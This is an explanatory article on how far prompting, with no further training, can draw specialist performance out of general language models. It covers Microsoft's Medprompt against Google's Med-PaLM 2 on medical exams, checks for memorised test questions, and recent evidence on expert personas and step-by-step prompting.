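# Eliciting expert-level performance from general language models by prompting instead of fine-tuning

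## What does it mean to draw expertise out of a general model?

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Developers train general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, on broad data without adapting them to one field. A specialist model is trained, or trained further, on data from a single field such as medicine or finance. A hospital or laboratory that wants specialist answers from a general-purpose model can train it further, which requires data, computing power and access to the model. Or it can leave the model as it is and change the prompt, the text that goes in. Anyone who can write can try prompting, so it matters how much expertise prompting can draw out.

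### The prompt and the weights

A language model is a neural network, and the strength of each connection in that network is a number called a weight. Large models have billions of them. Let θ stand for all the weights together. For a prompt x, the network gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer y, with tokens y₁ to yₙ, is therefore a product:

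p_θ(y | x) = p_θ(y₁ | x) × p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p_θ(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Prompting changes the input x, which is everything the model receives before it answers, including instructions, examples and reference text. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, θ, through further training, either on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

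*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) uses control theory to distinguish prompting, which searches for behaviour within the reachable set of a fixed model, from fine-tuning, which alters that set. Almost any answer is reachable if the prompt contains it, so the interesting prompts are those that somebody could write without knowing the answer. Some of these usable prompts work much better than others. If S(θ, x) is the model's average score on a task under prompt x, the elicitation gap is the best S(θ, x′) over all usable prompts x′, minus S(θ, x). Nobody can try every prompt, so any measured gap is a lower bound on the true one.

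Prompt optimisation and prompt tuning are easily confused. Prompt optimisation is an automatic search for better wording, guided by scores on example tasks, and it produces text that a person can read. Prompt tuning is a form of training that uses gradient descent, the standard training procedure, to find strings of numbers that go in front of the input. It requires access to the model's internals. Dingler counts only prompt optimisation as prompting. Like training, though, prompt optimisation can fit the prompt too closely to the questions its author could see. The usual protection is a held-out set of test questions that stay unseen until the prompt is finished.

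### What training leaves in the weights

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first pretrain a network on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, producing a base model with broad knowledge. They then refine it in post-training, through supervised fine-tuning and through reinforcement learning that rewards either answers people prefer or answers a program can check. Post-training can also produce a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, even when nobody asks for them. The general-purpose models on sale have already gone through both stages, so "without fine-tuning" can only mean without further training for the specialist task.

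Researchers disagree about how much of a model's ability comes from pretraining and how much from later training, and the answer affects how much prompting can achieve. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it the format in which to answer. If so, a good prompt should do much of what later training does. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, called the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. In their experiments, a handful of fine-tuning examples was enough to teach a model the style of the answers, but scores in mathematics and multi-step reasoning kept rising as they added more examples.

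Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, found a way to measure what the two camps were arguing about. They define the complexity of a task T at score δ, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score with the model's help:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, with access to θ, ≥ δ }

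The program may contain a prompt, a set of training examples or a small block of extra weights, so all three can be compared in bits. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the experiments give upper bounds. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with no help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte after compression, raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72.2%. Prompts mostly did best at the shortest lengths, training examples at middle lengths, and extra weights at the longest.

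Post-training raised the smaller SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it did more than draw out knowledge the model already had. It also let the models reach high scores with short programs, and beyond about 10,000 bits, longer programs hardly helped. Part of this second effect may be an artefact, since the developers of both model families had included GSM8K training data in post-training. Still, it helps explain why a short prompt can get strong results from a finished commercial model, at least on tasks that resemble what its developers trained it for.

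### From a bare instruction to an agent

The simplest prompt is just a request, such as "Which statistical test should I use for these data?" Researchers call this zero-shot because it contains no solved examples. A persona prompt adds a role ("you are an expert statistician"). An instruction to work step by step can get a model to produce a chain of thought when it would otherwise answer immediately.

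In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) measured how much solved examples in the prompt helped OpenAI's GPT-3, with its weights fixed. On the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, the model scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one solved example and 71.2% with several. The last score matched the best at the time among models that could not look anything up, including fine-tuned ones. GPT-3 struggled on some other tests even with examples, including one on whether one sentence follows from another. Few-shot prompting then typically meant 10 to 100 examples, as many as fit in the prompt. Later models accept far longer prompts, and using hundreds or thousands of examples is called many-shot prompting.

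A prompt can also include reference text, such as a handbook chapter or a laboratory's protocol. In retrieval, software searches a collection and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. A skill is a folder of written procedures, sometimes with scripts, that a model can open while it works. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes how skills load in stages. At first, the prompt contains only each skill's name and description. The model loads the full instructions when a task calls for them, and can load further files after that. In Anthropic's example, a skill for PDF forms includes a Python script that extracts the form's fields, and neither the script nor the PDF has to be in the prompt.

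Skills need a harness, the software that gives a model tools, files and instructions and runs it as an agent. The prompt grows as the model works, because the harness adds the result of each tool call to the text the model continues from.

Whether an agent with a search engine and a statistics package is still "only prompted" depends on the classification. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, put instructions, solved examples and retrieval into one class, "context injection", because none of them changes the model's weights. They put methods that use extra computation on a question, such as generating many answers and choosing the best, in a separate class. An earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) groups prompting with tools and agent software as "inference-time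 enhancements". Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use a still broader category, "post-training enhancements", which includes fine-tuning a system to use a web browser.

The clearest way to distinguish prompting from training is by whether the weights change. A result counts as prompting if nobody changed the weights for the task, provided that the account of it names every aid beyond the written prompt. These aids must be named because they can greatly improve performance. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the enhancements they surveyed helped more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. Retrieval can supply facts that were never in the weights, and a statistics package can do calculations that the model gets wrong. An ensemble, which runs the model several times on the same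 question and takes a majority vote, uses more computing time to improve accuracy. Even the solved examples in a prompt may come from the dataset that a rival team used for fine-tuning, in which case the prompted model still depends on specialists' data despite not being fine-tuned.

### Three meanings of "expert-level"

Sometimes "expert-level" means that a general-purpose model beats a specialist model on a test. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reported such a result in medicine, using a prompting method called Medprompt. This kind of result is good evidence about whether the specialist training was worth its cost for that test, but it doesn't show how either model compares with a person.

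In other studies, the phrase means matching human specialists on a test, often an examination written for them. The strength of such a result depends on the score used as the standard. Nori and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4, with five solved examples in the prompt, beat the pass mark of the United States medical licensing examination by more than 20 points. But a pass mark is only the minimum acceptable score, so exceeding it is a weaker result than equalling experienced doctors.

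The most demanding meaning is doing a specialist's work to a standard that an employer or client would accept. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this with tasks built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years' experience on average. It found that the best models were approaching these experts in the quality of their work, and that more context, more reasoning effort and more supporting software each helped. A year later, the research group Epoch AI tried newer models on its own everyday tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them as it would grade its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models averaged 65%. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six still newer models and found that none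 met the employee standard, although two of them topped Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

### Four reasons for failing a specialist task

When a general-purpose model gets a specialist question wrong, a natural conclusion is that it lacks the expertise. That is only one possibility.

The model may have misread the task or the format. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request for a table of world records in the 200 metres. Even a person could not be sure which columns to include until they saw a solved example.

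A model may have knowledge in its weights that it fails to use. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the source text up to the answer, then either let it continue the text or asked it a direct question. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the source text. Two of these were reversed, so that instead of asking at which club Oasis played their first gig, a question might ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. A fact counted as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either of the tests with the source text, and as known only if it was right more than half the time on each of the four questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when answering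 without thinking first. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly.

The most telling result for specialist fields is that the leading models had stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them less often, with a gap that often exceeded 25 percentage points. Much specialist knowledge is similarly obscure. However, Wikipedia is among the texts most likely to be in any training set, and models could have stored a much smaller share of the facts in a trade manual or a subscription journal.

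The model may lack the knowledge because the fact is too recent, too rare or private. In that case, thinking for longer lets it, at best, infer an answer from other facts.

The model may instead lack a skill. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes a model that cannot perform one of the component skills from one that can perform each of them but fails to combine them, though the two look alike from outside. In experiments with three small models, reinforcement learning could not teach the combination when none of the rollouts contained a complete solution, even if the model had mastered every component. A modest amount of supervised training on combinations allowed reinforcement learning to make progress. A prompt that lists the steps in order may combine the skills for the model, but it cannot supply a missing one. Further training may not supply it quickly either. *Physics of Language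 Models* (2026) reports that when pretraining left basic retrieval and reasoning operations weak, fine-tuning the full model did not repair them unless it ran for about as long as pretraining.

An example from statistics shows how the four can differ. Suppose a researcher measures the blood pressure of 20 patients before and after a treatment. The readings vary widely between patients, with a standard deviation of 15 units at each time, but the change within each patient varies less, with an average fall of 5 and a standard deviation of 8. A paired t-test works on the changes and gives t = 5 / (8/√20) ≈ 2.8, or a p-value of about 0.01, which most journals would accept as evidence of an effect. The model wrongly recommends a two-sample t-test, which treats the readings as if they came from 40 different people. That test gives t = 5 / (15 × √(2/20)) ≈ 1.05 and a p-value of about 0.30, so the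 researcher would fail to detect the effect.

| Cause | What happened | What might repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Task or format misread | The request mentioned 20 readings before and 20 after, and left out that they came from the same patients | A fuller description of the study |
| Knowledge present but unused | The model explains paired tests correctly if someone asks about them, but did not apply the rule here | An instruction to state first which readings are independent; a chain of thought |
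| Knowledge absent | The laboratory's unpublished analysis plan requires another test for this instrument | The plan itself, pasted in or retrieved; rewording the question will not help |
| Skill absent | Given a long trial with dropouts and repeat visits, the model cannot work out which readings depend on each other | A written procedure, if the model can perform each step; otherwise further training or a better model |

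The researcher cannot tell from the wrong recommendation alone which row applies, and has to try the repairs, starting with the easiest, to see which one works. Even repeated failures do not prove that the model lacks a skill because, as Qu points out, the researcher may have split the task into the wrong components or given the model too little support.

### One model for each field, 2020 to 2023

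For several years the working assumption was that each field needed its own model. Brown and colleagues wrote in 2020 that strong results typically required fine-tuning on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, with a new dataset for each task. Biomedical researchers went further and pretrained whole models on their own literature, including PubMedBERT, BioGPT and BioMedLM. Nori and colleagues, who set out to challenge the assumption, grant that training on a field's own text gave this first generation a clear advantage at that model size. Google then fine-tuned its large general model PaLM into Med-PaLM, with training examples from a panel of five clinicians, and Bloomberg built BloombergGPT for finance. In November 2023 Nori and colleagues still called it a "prevalent assumption" that a generalist could not match specialist models without intensive training in the speciality. They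 tested this assumption in medicine, where the specialist models were strongest.

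## How did a prompted general model beat one trained on medicine?

Both systems in this comparison appeared in March 2023. Google announced Med-PaLM 2, the successor to Med-PaLM, on 14 March. Six days later, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) reported how OpenAI's new GPT-4 did on medical examinations.

The prompt was deliberately simple, to test what GPT-4 could do without help. It had one line introducing multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge, followed by the question and its options. The software restricted the model's reply to a single letter, so it could not reason in writing. One of the main tests was MedQA, which has 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination. GPT-4 got 78.9% right with no solved examples in the prompt and 81.4% with five randomly chosen ones. Its predecessor,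 GPT-3.5, got 53.6% with five examples.

Two quick attempts to improve the results had little effect. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step did not raise its score on a sample licensing examination. Replacing the random examples with ones that clinicians had selected for Google raised the MedQA score by one point but slightly lowered the scores in three other comparisons.

The team had access to GPT-4-base, the pretrained model before OpenAI's post-training, and using it made more difference. It scored 86.1% on MedQA with five examples. Post-training made GPT-4 safer and better at following instructions, but seems to have lowered the model's MedQA score by almost five points.

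### How Google built Med-PaLM 2

In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned PaLM 2, a general-purpose model, on 193,000 multiple-choice questions with their answers. Of these, 10,178 came from the training portion of MedQA and the rest from MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. They added only 64 examples of long answers to health questions, but gave these a quarter of the weight in the training mixture.

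Med-PaLM 2 also relied on elaborate prompting. In a scheme called ensemble refinement, the model first writes 11 chains of thought, each with an answer. It is then given all 11 in a new prompt and asked for an improved explanation and answer. This second step runs 33 times, and the most common answer becomes the final one. Each exam question therefore takes 44 calls to the model.

With five plain examples, Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% on MedQA. A vote over 11 chains of thought raised this to 83.7%, and ensemble refinement raised it to 85.4%. A variant that Google fine-tuned on MedQA alone reached 86.5%, the score GPT-4 had to beat.

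### The Medprompt algorithm

By November 2023, Nori and colleagues had combined several prompting techniques into Medprompt. It needs a set of training questions with an answer key, and it begins by preparing them:

1. A small model converts each training question into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Questions with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. GPT-4 reads each training question and writes a chain of thought and an answer.
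3. The software checks the answer against the key. If it is right, the question goes into a pool together with its embedding, reasoning and answer. If it is wrong, the software discards the question, on the assumption that nobody can trust the reasoning.

When a test question Q arrives, the software does the following:

4. It computes the embedding v_Q and finds the five questions in the pool that are closest to it. The measure is cosine distance, 1 − (v_q · v_Q) / (‖v_q‖ ‖v_Q‖), which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.
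5. It builds a prompt from those five questions, with GPT-4's own reasoning and answers, and puts the test question at the end.
6. It runs this prompt five times, shuffling the answer options each time. GPT-4 writes a new chain of thought and picks an answer in each run.
7. It takes the mode, the most common of the five answers.

Shuffling the options counters language models' tendency to pick some positions in a list more often than others, whatever the options contain. It also makes the five chains of thought more varied, which improves the vote.

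Nori and colleagues print a training question about a 22-year-old marathon runner with pain in his right ribs. Ribs 4 and 5 have an "exhalation dysfunction", meaning that they do not rise properly when he breathes in. The test-taker must choose the muscle that would be most useful in correcting this: the anterior scalene, the latissimus dorsi, the pectoralis minor or the quadratus lumborum. The answer is the pectoralis minor. Google's experts explain in one sentence that it is the only one of the four that attaches to the third to fifth ribs.

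GPT-4's longer explanation mentions the same attachment and reaches the same answer, but it wrongly adds that the muscle lowers the ribs when the shoulder blade is fixed. The muscle raises them, which is why it helps here. The filter in step 3 misses this mistake because it checks only the final answer. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that faulty reasoning can get past the filter, though they found it effective enough to keep.

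Suppose that the same question had been in the test instead. The votes in this table are invented:

| Run | Order of the options | Letter chosen | Muscle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A scalene, B latissimus, C pectoralis, D quadratus | C | Pectoralis minor |
| 2 | A pectoralis, B quadratus, C scalene, D latissimus | A | Pectoralis minor |
| 3 | A latissimus, B scalene, C quadratus, D pectoralis | B | Anterior scalene |
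| 4 | A quadratus, B pectoralis, C latissimus, D scalene | B | Pectoralis minor |
| 5 | A scalene, B quadratus, C pectoralis, D latissimus | A | Anterior scalene |

The software converts the letters back into muscles before it counts, so the pectoralis minor wins three votes to two. If GPT-4 tended to choose A when it was unsure, shuffling would spread those guesses over all four muscles instead of concentrating them on one. But the vote cannot correct a mistake that GPT-4 makes in most runs.

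### The scores

Medprompt scored 90.2% on MedQA, the first result above 90%. Its error rate was 27% lower than that of Med-PaLM 2's best result (9.8% versus 13.5%). With 20 examples and 11 runs per question, Medprompt reached 90.6%, only about five more correct answers out of 1,273.

Medprompt made 5 calls per test question, compared with 44 for Med-PaLM 2. Medprompt's count excludes preparation, where one pass over 10,178 training questions adds about eight calls per MedQA test question, and further passes with shuffled options add more. The preparation happens only once, so its share of the total calls shrinks as the system answers more questions.

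Nori and colleagues ran the same method on eight other sets of medical and biological questions. Six come from MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects. Another, PubMedQA, asks for a yes, no or maybe answer based on a research abstract.

| Test | Questions | GPT-4, simple prompt | Med-PaLM 2, best | GPT-4, Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 81.4% | 86.5% | 90.2% |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 72.4% | 72.3% | 79.1% |
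| PubMedQA | 500 | 75.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| Clinical knowledge (MMLU) | 265 | 86.4% | 88.7% | 95.8% |
| Medical genetics (MMLU) | 100 | 92.0% | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| Anatomy (MMLU) | 135 | 80.0% | 84.4% | 89.6% |
| Professional medicine (MMLU) | 272 | 93.8% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| College biology (MMLU) | 144 | 95.1% | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| College medicine (MMLU) | 173 | 76.9% | 83.2% | 89.0% |

The table may slightly favor Google's model, since its column takes the best of several prompting strategies for each test, while Medprompt used one strategy throughout. Even so, Medprompt only tied Google's model on professional medicine, and it led by just one question on PubMedQA and three in college biology.

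The large tests are more informative. Medprompt led Med-PaLM 2 by about 47 questions on MedQA and more than 280 on MedMCQA. Google had trained Med-PaLM 2 on 182,822 questions from the MedMCQA collection, yet GPT-4 matched it there with a simple prompt.

### What each part contributed

To see which parts of Medprompt mattered, the team added them one at a time and measured the MedQA score after each step. Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting* gives the results:

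| Prompt | MedQA score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 81.7% | |
| Five random examples | 83.9% | +2.2 |
| The same, with GPT-4's own chains of thought | 87.3% | +3.4 |
| Nearest examples instead of random ones | 88.4% | +1.1 |
| Five runs with shuffled options, majority vote | 90.2% | +1.8 |

Nori and colleagues put the gain from shuffling and voting at 2.2 points rather than 1.8. They may have used the larger version's score of 90.6%, which is 2.2 points above 88.4%. With either figure, the chains of thought contributed the most.

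These gains depend on the order in which the team added the parts, because the parts affect one another. *Small Model Syndrome*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, tested Medprompt's components on Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model with 8 billion weights. With no examples and no reasoning, the model scored 47.4% on MedQA. Adding five random examples lowered the score to 41.7%, and adding chains of thought then raised it by 19 points to 60.7%. When the request for reasoning came first, it raised the score by 17 points to 64.0%, and adding the examples then lowered it by 3 points to the same 60.7%.

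The fair solution is to average each part's contribution over all possible orders of adding the parts, which gives the Shapley value. Nori and colleagues considered this but left it for later work because it would have taken far more runs. They describe their figures as reasonable approximations. Interaction between the parts might also explain why asking GPT-4 to think step by step had not helped in March, when the prompt contained no examples, although that test used different questions.

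The small model's results also show that Medprompt's techniques don't all help every model. Including solved examples improved GPT-4's score but lowered Llama's. Voting over shuffled options raised Llama's score by about two points, similar to the gain for GPT-4.

The last few points of accuracy were expensive. Running the whole MedQA test cost roughly $5 with no examples and $200 with Medprompt at late-2024 prices, according to a chart in Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models*.

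### GPT-4's reasoning against the clinicians'

For its Med-PaLM models, Google had used solved examples with reasoning written by experts. Nori and colleagues tested GPT-4 with those examples and with examples whose reasoning GPT-4 had written itself. Both prompts contained five fixed examples, and neither used voting. GPT-4 scored 83.8% with the experts' reasoning and 86.9% with its own.

The experts' score is almost the same as the 83.9% GPT-4 got from five random examples with no reasoning. Their explanations therefore seem to have added nothing, which fits the March finding that clinicians' choice of examples hardly mattered.

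GPT-4's explanations were longer than the clinicians' and went in smaller steps, and Nori and colleagues suggest that they may have suited the model better. They also suggest that the clinicians' examples may carry assumptions that do not hold for every question. The comparison cannot separate these possibilities, and it does not show that GPT-4 explains medicine better than clinicians do. A test with expert reasoning of the same length and detail would have helped.

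### Did the prompt fit the test too closely?

Nori and colleagues held out a random 20% of each dataset until they had finished designing the prompt. Across the nine datasets, Medprompt averaged 90.6% on the questions the team had worked with and 91.3% on the held-out ones. It scored higher on the held-out questions in six of the nine datasets. This is good evidence that the team had not overfitted the prompt to the questions they worked with.

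The comparison with held-out questions cannot rule out that GPT-4 had seen the test questions during training. The datasets were public, and the held-out questions came from the same datasets as the others, so any leak would probably have raised both scores. In March the team had tested for memorisation by giving GPT-4 part of a question and checking whether it could reproduce the rest. GPT-4 reproduced questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, almost word for word 17% of the time. On official licensing material, most of which was behind a paywall, it never reached even a 50% match. Nori and colleagues point out that a match is strong evidence that a model has seen a text, but that failing to find one does little to show that it hasn't.

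Better evidence came from an examination held after OpenAI released the model. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo on 275 Japanese-language questions from Japan's national medical licensing examination of February 2024. The model scored 87.3% with five examples and 92.7% with Medprompt, a gain that memorised questions cannot explain because the examination came after the model. The pass mark is usually around 80%.

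The method also worked outside medicine. Nori and colleagues applied it without changes to MMLU tests in electrical engineering, machine learning, philosophy, accounting, law and psychology, and to two sets of nursing questions. On average it beat a prompt with no examples by 7.3 points, about the same as its 7.1-point gain on the medical tests. In December 2023, Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* reported a smaller improvement on the whole of MMLU, from 86.4% with a five-example prompt to 89.1%. The team reached 90.1% only by mixing in answers from simpler prompts, so the elaborate prompt was not always better.

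These results show that Medprompt improves GPT-4 in other fields, but the team did not test whether it beats a model trained on law or engineering.

### How much of the win came from prompting?

Medprompt changes no weights, but it does use specialist data. People with medical knowledge wrote the training questions and the answer key, and without the key the software could not filter GPT-4's reasoning. Google's team had fine-tuned Med-PaLM 2 on the same kind of material. Nori and colleagues therefore overstate when they write that having GPT-4 write its own reasoning removes the dependence on human expertise and medical datasets. In their 2024 paper, they themselves describe Medprompt as a form of retrieval.

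The method may not need much of this data, though. GPT-4 scored 86.9% with just five fixed examples, its own reasoning and one call per question, about the same as Med-PaLM 2's 86.5%. Searching thousands of questions for the nearest examples added only about a point. Five examples cannot contain the facts needed for 1,273 different questions, so most of the knowledge must have been in GPT-4's weights already, and the prompt helped the model use it.

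A serious problem with comparing GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 is that they had different base models. Google also used both training and prompting, so the comparison doesn't set one method against the other. With five plain examples each, GPT-4 scored 83.9% in Microsoft's ablation and the main version of Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7%, a gap of 4.2 points. With elaborate prompting for both, the scores were 90.2% and 85.4%, a gap of 4.8 points. Prompting helped the two models by about the same amount, so GPT-4's final lead came mainly from its higher starting score.

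The prompting still mattered, because without it GPT-4 would have stayed below Med-PaLM 2's best score. Nobody in this comparison fine-tuned GPT-4 on medical questions or ran Medprompt on PaLM 2, so the result does not show that medical fine-tuning is useless. Either experiment would have shown what fine-tuning adds to a given model. Nori and colleagues expected that prompting and fine-tuning might work well together.

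Even the gain within GPT-4 is smaller than it first looks. The 81.4% in the main table comes from the first release of GPT-4, but Nori and colleagues report that they ran Medprompt on GPT-4 Turbo. In the ablation, five random examples gave 83.9%. If the newer model explains the difference between those two scores, about 2.5 of the 8.8 points between 81.4% and Medprompt's 90.2% came from the model and 6.3 from the better prompt. Later models made much of the prompting unnecessary on this test. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 3* (2025) reports that GPT-4o reached 91.0% with a plain chain-of-thought prompt. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 96.0% with no examples.

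### Tests with one right answer

Every test in the study uses questions with a short list of possible answers and an answer key. Medprompt relies on this format when it discards reasoning that leads to an answer different from the key, shuffles the options, and picks the answer with the most votes. A letter to a patient or a treatment plan has no options to shuffle, and five versions of it will rarely be identical, so votes are hard to count. Nori and colleagues suggest choosing the text whose embedding is closest to the others, or asking the model to pick the best one, but did not test either idea.

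Singhal and colleagues at Google also tested Med-PaLM 2 on longer answers. They asked doctors to compare its answers to 1,066 health questions with answers by other doctors. The raters preferred the model's answers on eight of nine measures, including agreement with medical consensus and risk of harm. On the ninth, the model's answers more often included inaccurate or irrelevant material. They were also longer than the doctors' answers, which may have improved their ratings. No such comparison included GPT-4 with Medprompt, so its win covers only exam questions, although Google had also trained Med-PaLM 2 to write longer answers.

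Nori and colleagues did not take high scores on multiple-choice examinations as a sign that the system would be useful with real patients, since these exams leave out much of what doctors do. They also warned that a better prompt might reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to notice. They did not know whether raising the average score would serve all groups of patients equally well.

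## Do expert personas, worked examples and step-by-step instructions still help?

The Medprompt results came from GPT-4, which OpenAI had not trained to reason at length before answering. Users of that generation of models learned to assign an expert role, ask for step-by-step work and show solved examples. Developers have since trained many models to reason without being asked, and these three techniques no longer have the effects they had in 2023.

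### The early case for expert personas

*ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) automated the writing of persona prompts. For each request, GPT-3.5 first wrote a description of a suitable expert, guided by three sample descriptions. For a request to describe the structure of an atom, it wrote a full paragraph about a physicist who specialises in atomic structure. It then answered the request with that description in the prompt. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with GPT-3.5's ordinary ones, and rated the persona answer better in 48.5% of cases and the ordinary answer better in 23%.

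The persona answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108, and model judges are known to favour longer answers. The comparison did not measure whether the answers were right. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tested the method on reasoning questions with known answers and found an average gain of 1%, too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.21).

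### Personas change style more than accuracy

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) at the University of Southern California looked for a pattern in these mixed results. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, they tested 12 personas on six open models, most of them small. The score on MMLU's multiple-choice questions fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one.

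Results differed on open-ended tasks. On MT-Bench, where another model marks answers out of 10, long personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered the coding score by 0.65. On one test, a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%.

A persona can make a model get an easy question wrong. In one example, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly worked out that only one of the 36 outcomes totals less than 3, which gives 35/36. With a mathematician persona, it added 3 and 6 to get nine outcomes.

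Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall. This would explain why longer personas reduced factual accuracy more while improving style more. But some of the lost accuracy may come from answers in the wrong format. With expert personas, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU's social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model probably sometimes failed to answer in the required format.

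A simpler reason not to expect much from a persona on factual questions is that it does not change the model's weights, and "you are an expert anatomist" contains no anatomy. It can only make some of the model's possible answers more likely than others. The role alone is enough for a model to imitate the vocabulary and structure of expert writing. A persona might in principle also help a model recall a stored fact that it cannot easily retrieve, but a question about rib muscles already points to anatomy, so the role adds little.

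A role is more useful when the request leaves open what kind of answer the user wants. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction pipeline. The words "as a data scientist" supplied none of the knowledge needed for a better answer, but adding them led the model to address the shortage of septic patients in the data and propose a way to show clinicians why the program had flagged someone. The model also warned that giving large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury.

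### What a persona costs on current models

Ji and colleagues took tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, and ran each task with and without that role on eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. A model judge rated the depth of expert content in the answers, and it agreed with three human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. Personas raised the depth score by 7.7% of the scale for GPT-5.4 and 10.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, but made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−0.2%). It is unclear from the study whether personas made the answers more accurate, because the direction of that effect depended on which model was the judge.

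The drawback was easier to measure because each task came with requirements that a program could check, such as a word count, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase. The share of answers that met them fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. The drop was just as large after the researchers adjusted for the answers' greater length. Most of the failures involved the content of the answer, and requirements about its outer structure were affected less. A user who needs both an expert tone and an exact format therefore has reason to check the format separately.

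Whether the extra depth is welcome depends on the question. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. Another model marked the answers out of 5:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Expert depth | Clarity | Average of six measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| General expert role | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
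| Role chosen to fit the question | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

Roles made answers deeper but less clear, which the average score doesn't show. Well-chosen roles helped slightly with requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain when climbing stairs, and they did best in medicine and psychology. For explanations, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, the plain prompt scored better. Answers given in a role were longer and contained more caveats and technical terms, which a worried patient may value more than a student does.

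The best recent evidence for personas comes from *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models on seven sets of questions. Combining a role with a request to think step by step beat both a plain prompt and a step-by-step prompt in about two-thirds of cases. But the published results include only the best role and the best position for it in the prompt for each model and test. Selecting these after seeing the scores favours the combination because it had more attempts. The study also has no significance tests.

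Its largest gain also looks doubtful. Gemma3-12B rose from 23.2% to 67.3% on AQuA-RAT, a set of five-option algebra questions, when given a role. The starting score is close to the 20% expected from guessing, yet the same model solved about 85% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. It is more likely that the scoring program misread the format of the answers the model gave without the role than that the role taught it algebra.

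The results for mismatched roles in the same study support the same conclusion. When told to act as a poet, Gemma2-9B scored 3.9% on the algebra questions, compared with 55.5% when given a suitable role. Random guessing would score about 20%, so a loss of algebra ability alone can't explain the result. Most of the answers probably contained no letter that the program could recognise.

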